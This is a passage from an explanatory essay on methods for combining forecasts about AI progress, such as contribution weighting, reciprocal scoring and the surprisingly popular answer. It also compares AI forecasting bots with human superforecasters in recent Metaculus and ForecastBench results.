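| Three separate pieces | 0.119 | 0.074 |
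| One shared piece | 0.210 | 0.231 |

On these figures, squaring is worthwhile if the chance that the evidence is separate exceeds about 32%. Forecasters of AI often rely on the same few measurements and on one another's predicted dates, so an analyst should be more reluctant to extremise their forecasts than those of people who did their own research.

Pushing the group's forecast away from 50% also assumes that everyone started there. Suppose that the three people started at 10%, because such events are rare, and each found separate evidence that raised her forecast to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.9, so all three together would raise the forecast from 10% to 86%. Squaring the group's odds would instead lower it from 30% to 16%. For an event without precedent, such as the automation of AI research, nobody knows the right starting point, so a rule that worked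 on elections could move the forecast in the wrong direction.

### Rewarding people who improve the crowd

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) measures a forecaster's contribution to a group, which her own Brier score doesn't show, by scoring the crowd's average forecast with and without her. The method gives weight only to people who improve the crowd's score on past questions.

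Suppose ten people forecast two events, and both happen. Nine of them gave the first event 90% and the second 20%. The tenth gave the first 20% and the second 90%. All ten have the same Brier score, 0.325, where lower is better. Their average forecasts are 83% and 27%, which score 0.281. Without the tenth person, the crowd's score would rise to 0.325, so she improved it by 0.044. Without one of the other nine, it would fall to 0.277, so that person made the crowd slightly less accurate. A ranking by individual accuracy would not show this difference, because all ten would tie.

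In a test with 1,233 people and almost 200 current events, Budescu and Chen found that contribution weights produced better forecasts than equal weights or weights based on each person's own accuracy. The result also held for economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. In the slides *Contribution weighted model*, Chen attributes the advantage to people who know something that the crowd doesn't, and adds that the method works best when the crowd includes people with forecasting training or teamwork experience. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) also reported favourable results using several years of data from a geopolitical tournament. The people who devised the method ran these tests, so an independent test would be more convincing.

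Contribution weights seem well suited to AI forecasting, where many people repeat the dates of a few prominent forecasters. Someone who always copies Ajeya Cotra's dates adds little to a group that already includes her. But in the last few years, almost anyone who expected faster AI progress than the crowd would have had a positive contribution on benchmark questions. The weight could then go to all of these people, including those whose reasons were no better than the crowd's.

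An analyst also needs a way to judge forecasters who have answered few questions. In 2021, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that psychological measures, especially of intelligence, helped predict later accuracy while forecasters' records were short. As more questions resolved, past accuracy became the better predictor.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

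Unequal weights help only if the analyst can estimate them well. Suppose A and B forecast the dates of AI milestones. A's average squared error is 100, B's is 150, and their errors are independent. Under the formula for how far a listener should move towards an adviser, A should get a weight of 0.6. Even with these ideal weights, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of 60, only 4% lower than the 62.5 from equal weights.

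In practice, the analyst has to estimate the 100 and the 150 from past forecasts. If she has only ten forecasts from each person and the errors follow a bell curve, luck distorts the weights enough to raise the expected error to about 65, which is worse than with equal weights. The estimated weights do as well as equal weights at about 22 questions, and with 100 questions they reduce the error to about 60.6. AI questions often share causes, so more of them would be needed.

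Weighting helps much more when one forecaster is far worse than the other. If B's average squared error were 900, the best weights would reduce the expected squared error from 250 to 90. Dropping bad forecasters is therefore an easier way to reduce error than ranking good ones.

Tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots, on the site Metaculus illustrate this. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analyses the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots. Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions, then compared teams of the highest-ranked bots with ten skilled human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, on 99 other questions. A team's forecast was the median or mean of its members' forecasts, so each member had equal weight. Teams were scored relative to the Pros, with zero meaning a tie and a negative score meaning that the bots did worse.

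The top-ranked bot scored −4.51 alone. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear differences between sizes. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined, until the decline levelled off at about 50 members. The gap between small and large teams was even clearer in the summer tournament, where the ten best bots together scored −0.26 and all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

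An analyst with a moderate number of resolved questions could likewise use past scores to choose a small group and then weight its members equally. She should still choose people who don't all think alike. The developer of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included Grok in a group of models partly because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

### Scoring people on how well they predict one another

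None of these records directly tests a forecast for 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward careful answers to such long-range questions without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to do careful work, her best strategy is to do the same work and give the answer she reaches.

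Other strategies can also succeed. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. If they all give the same figure, even if that figure is zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

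To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working as hard as Anna. The third assumption is doubtful for AI, because the experts and superforecasters in the XPT argued about extinction for four months and still disagreed widely.

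Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods on questions that did resolve. Forecasters scored reciprocally were about as accurate as those scored against actual outcomes, and both groups did better than forecasters who weren't scored. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the reciprocal group was slightly less accurate than the outcome-scored group, though the difference could be due to chance, and that it spent as much time and consulted as many sources. It also says that the experiment was closer to a related method, which scores people against a stand-in for the truth, than to the full reciprocal method.

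In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking holds up well in hindsight. But nobody could observe how many people would have died under the policies the government didn't choose, so the study shows that the method is practical but not that the forecasts were accurate. In a later paper, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about existential risk.

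Reciprocal scoring can also encourage people to hide what they know. An AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model has an incentive to ignore it when predicting the other group's median if nobody in that group has seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, such as an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A larger group doesn't help with a secret that no member can discover.

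The most serious problem is that the median may be wrong. In 2022, the superforecasters in XPT gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Suppose one of them had privately thought the chance was 30%. If she had been scored on predicting the group, her best answer would have been 2.3%. AI did reach that standard, so her private forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.95 for the group's forecast (lower is better).

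### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another method in 2017, in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Matoulkova explains in a master's thesis on combining judgements that the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people chose another one.

In their best-known example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore receives more votes than people predicted, so the method correctly chooses it.

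Suppose researchers vote on whether AI will automate most AI research by 2035. If it will, 40% of them will have seen convincing evidence and will vote yes. If it won't, 10% will vote yes by mistake. They all know these two percentages but not which applies, so they predict a yes vote between 10% and 40%, say 20% on average. If 40% vote yes, that is more than they predicted, so the method's answer is yes despite a 60% majority for no. If only 10% vote yes, its answer is no.

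Real researchers don't know percentages like these. If 3% of people believed the Earth was flat and everyone expected only 1% to, that belief would count as surprisingly popular. The method also can't correct a mistake that everybody shares and expects others to share, such as trust in a flawed benchmark. Some related methods pay people partly for predicting one another's answers, so someone who knows the usual opinion in the field can earn that money even if the opinion is wrong.

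People can also misjudge what their own colleagues think. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what they thought the median answer in their own field would be. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their median was 50%. The seven professional forecasters guessed too high, at about 30%, when their median was 15%.

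If the AI specialists had answered only with their guesses about one another, as reciprocal scoring encourages, the result would have been about 32%. An analyst following the logic of the surprisingly popular answer might instead choose a figure above 50%, because the specialists were more confident than they expected one another to be. The same reasoning would suggest a figure below 15% for the forecasters, which would push the two groups even further apart.

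Caviola and Saad suggest that some people may have kept quiet about early dates because of social pressure, and that people who expected digital minds soon may have been more willing to take part. If the second explanation is correct, the AI specialists might have been right about their field as a whole and wrong only about the colleagues who answered the survey. An organiser would have to know which explanation was correct before using the specialists' guesses to adjust a forecast.

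### AI systems as forecasters

A bot can build a scored record much faster than most people. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament answered 288 questions in just over three months. But a bot's record belongs to one version of the system, and its developer may soon replace the underlying model. Developers can test a new version on old questions by giving it only information from before the event, as Hindustan Times describes, but they have to make sure that the model didn't learn the answer in training.

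Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result for past calibration errors, and keep it from getting too close to 0% or 100%. This limit protects a bot from the enormous penalty under logarithmic scoring for being certain and wrong.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test of AI forecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions about data series such as share prices, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

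For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, because a test with too few questions could also miss a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

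Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and rarely updated their answers. Discussion and updating are normally a large part of how they work. This is a good reason not to claim that AI has matched a superforecasting team at its best, but AI may still have matched superforecasters working alone, which is closer to what the institute tested.

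Good Judgment also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little judgement about unfamiliar events. The systems may also be copying market prices, which may be useful to people who never look at markets but doesn't give anyone a second opinion. In earlier results from the institute, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that its testers had given it. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous post from August 2026, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than someone who repeated the market price, and that none demonstrably did better.

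An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that with enough attempts, some system will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. Luck in separate attempts is unlikely to explain why 17 systems beat it, but a mistake in the adjusted 2024 score could, because all 17 were compared with that score.

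Metaculus avoids comparing bots with an old human score by giving the bots and the Pros the same new questions. It also hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited the Pros' large lead in these tournaments as evidence that people were still ahead. The spring results, published in September, showed that most of this lead had gone. The summer results followed on 1 December.

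| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the summer was tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions (p = 0.935). Pros still had the four highest individual scores and took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Perhaps combining forecasts helps the bots more, because different bots make different mistakes. The Pros' team forecast only combined their separate answers, so the result doesn't test Good Judgment's point about discussion.

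In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027. In a LEAP survey published the same month, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's superforecaster score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Although AI only tied, it came close to winning earlier than those dates might have led people to expect.

The bots' records are mostly on short-term questions, so they have the same weakness as a human's short-term record on questions about AI in 2050. Governments also want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new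 test. Until its results are in, a bot's success at predicting whether a law will pass is weak evidence that it can predict the law's effects.

Hindustan Times reports that the company Preseen is trying to improve its bot by scoring news pundits' past predictions and using the scores to decide which pundits the bot should take into account. Choosing pundits by measured accuracy instead of fame could help, as Tetlock's finding that famous experts forecast worse than obscure ones suggests.

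But pundits rarely give probabilities, so someone has to decide what their words meant. If a pundit says that AI will "probably" replace accountants by 2030 and it doesn't, the Brier score for that prediction is 0.36 if "probably" means 60% and 0.64 if it means 80%. Most pundits also make few predictions that anyone can check. Someone who made three a year could need decades to build a record long enough to separate skill from luck. Preseen may be able to identify the worst pundits much sooner than it can rank the good ones.
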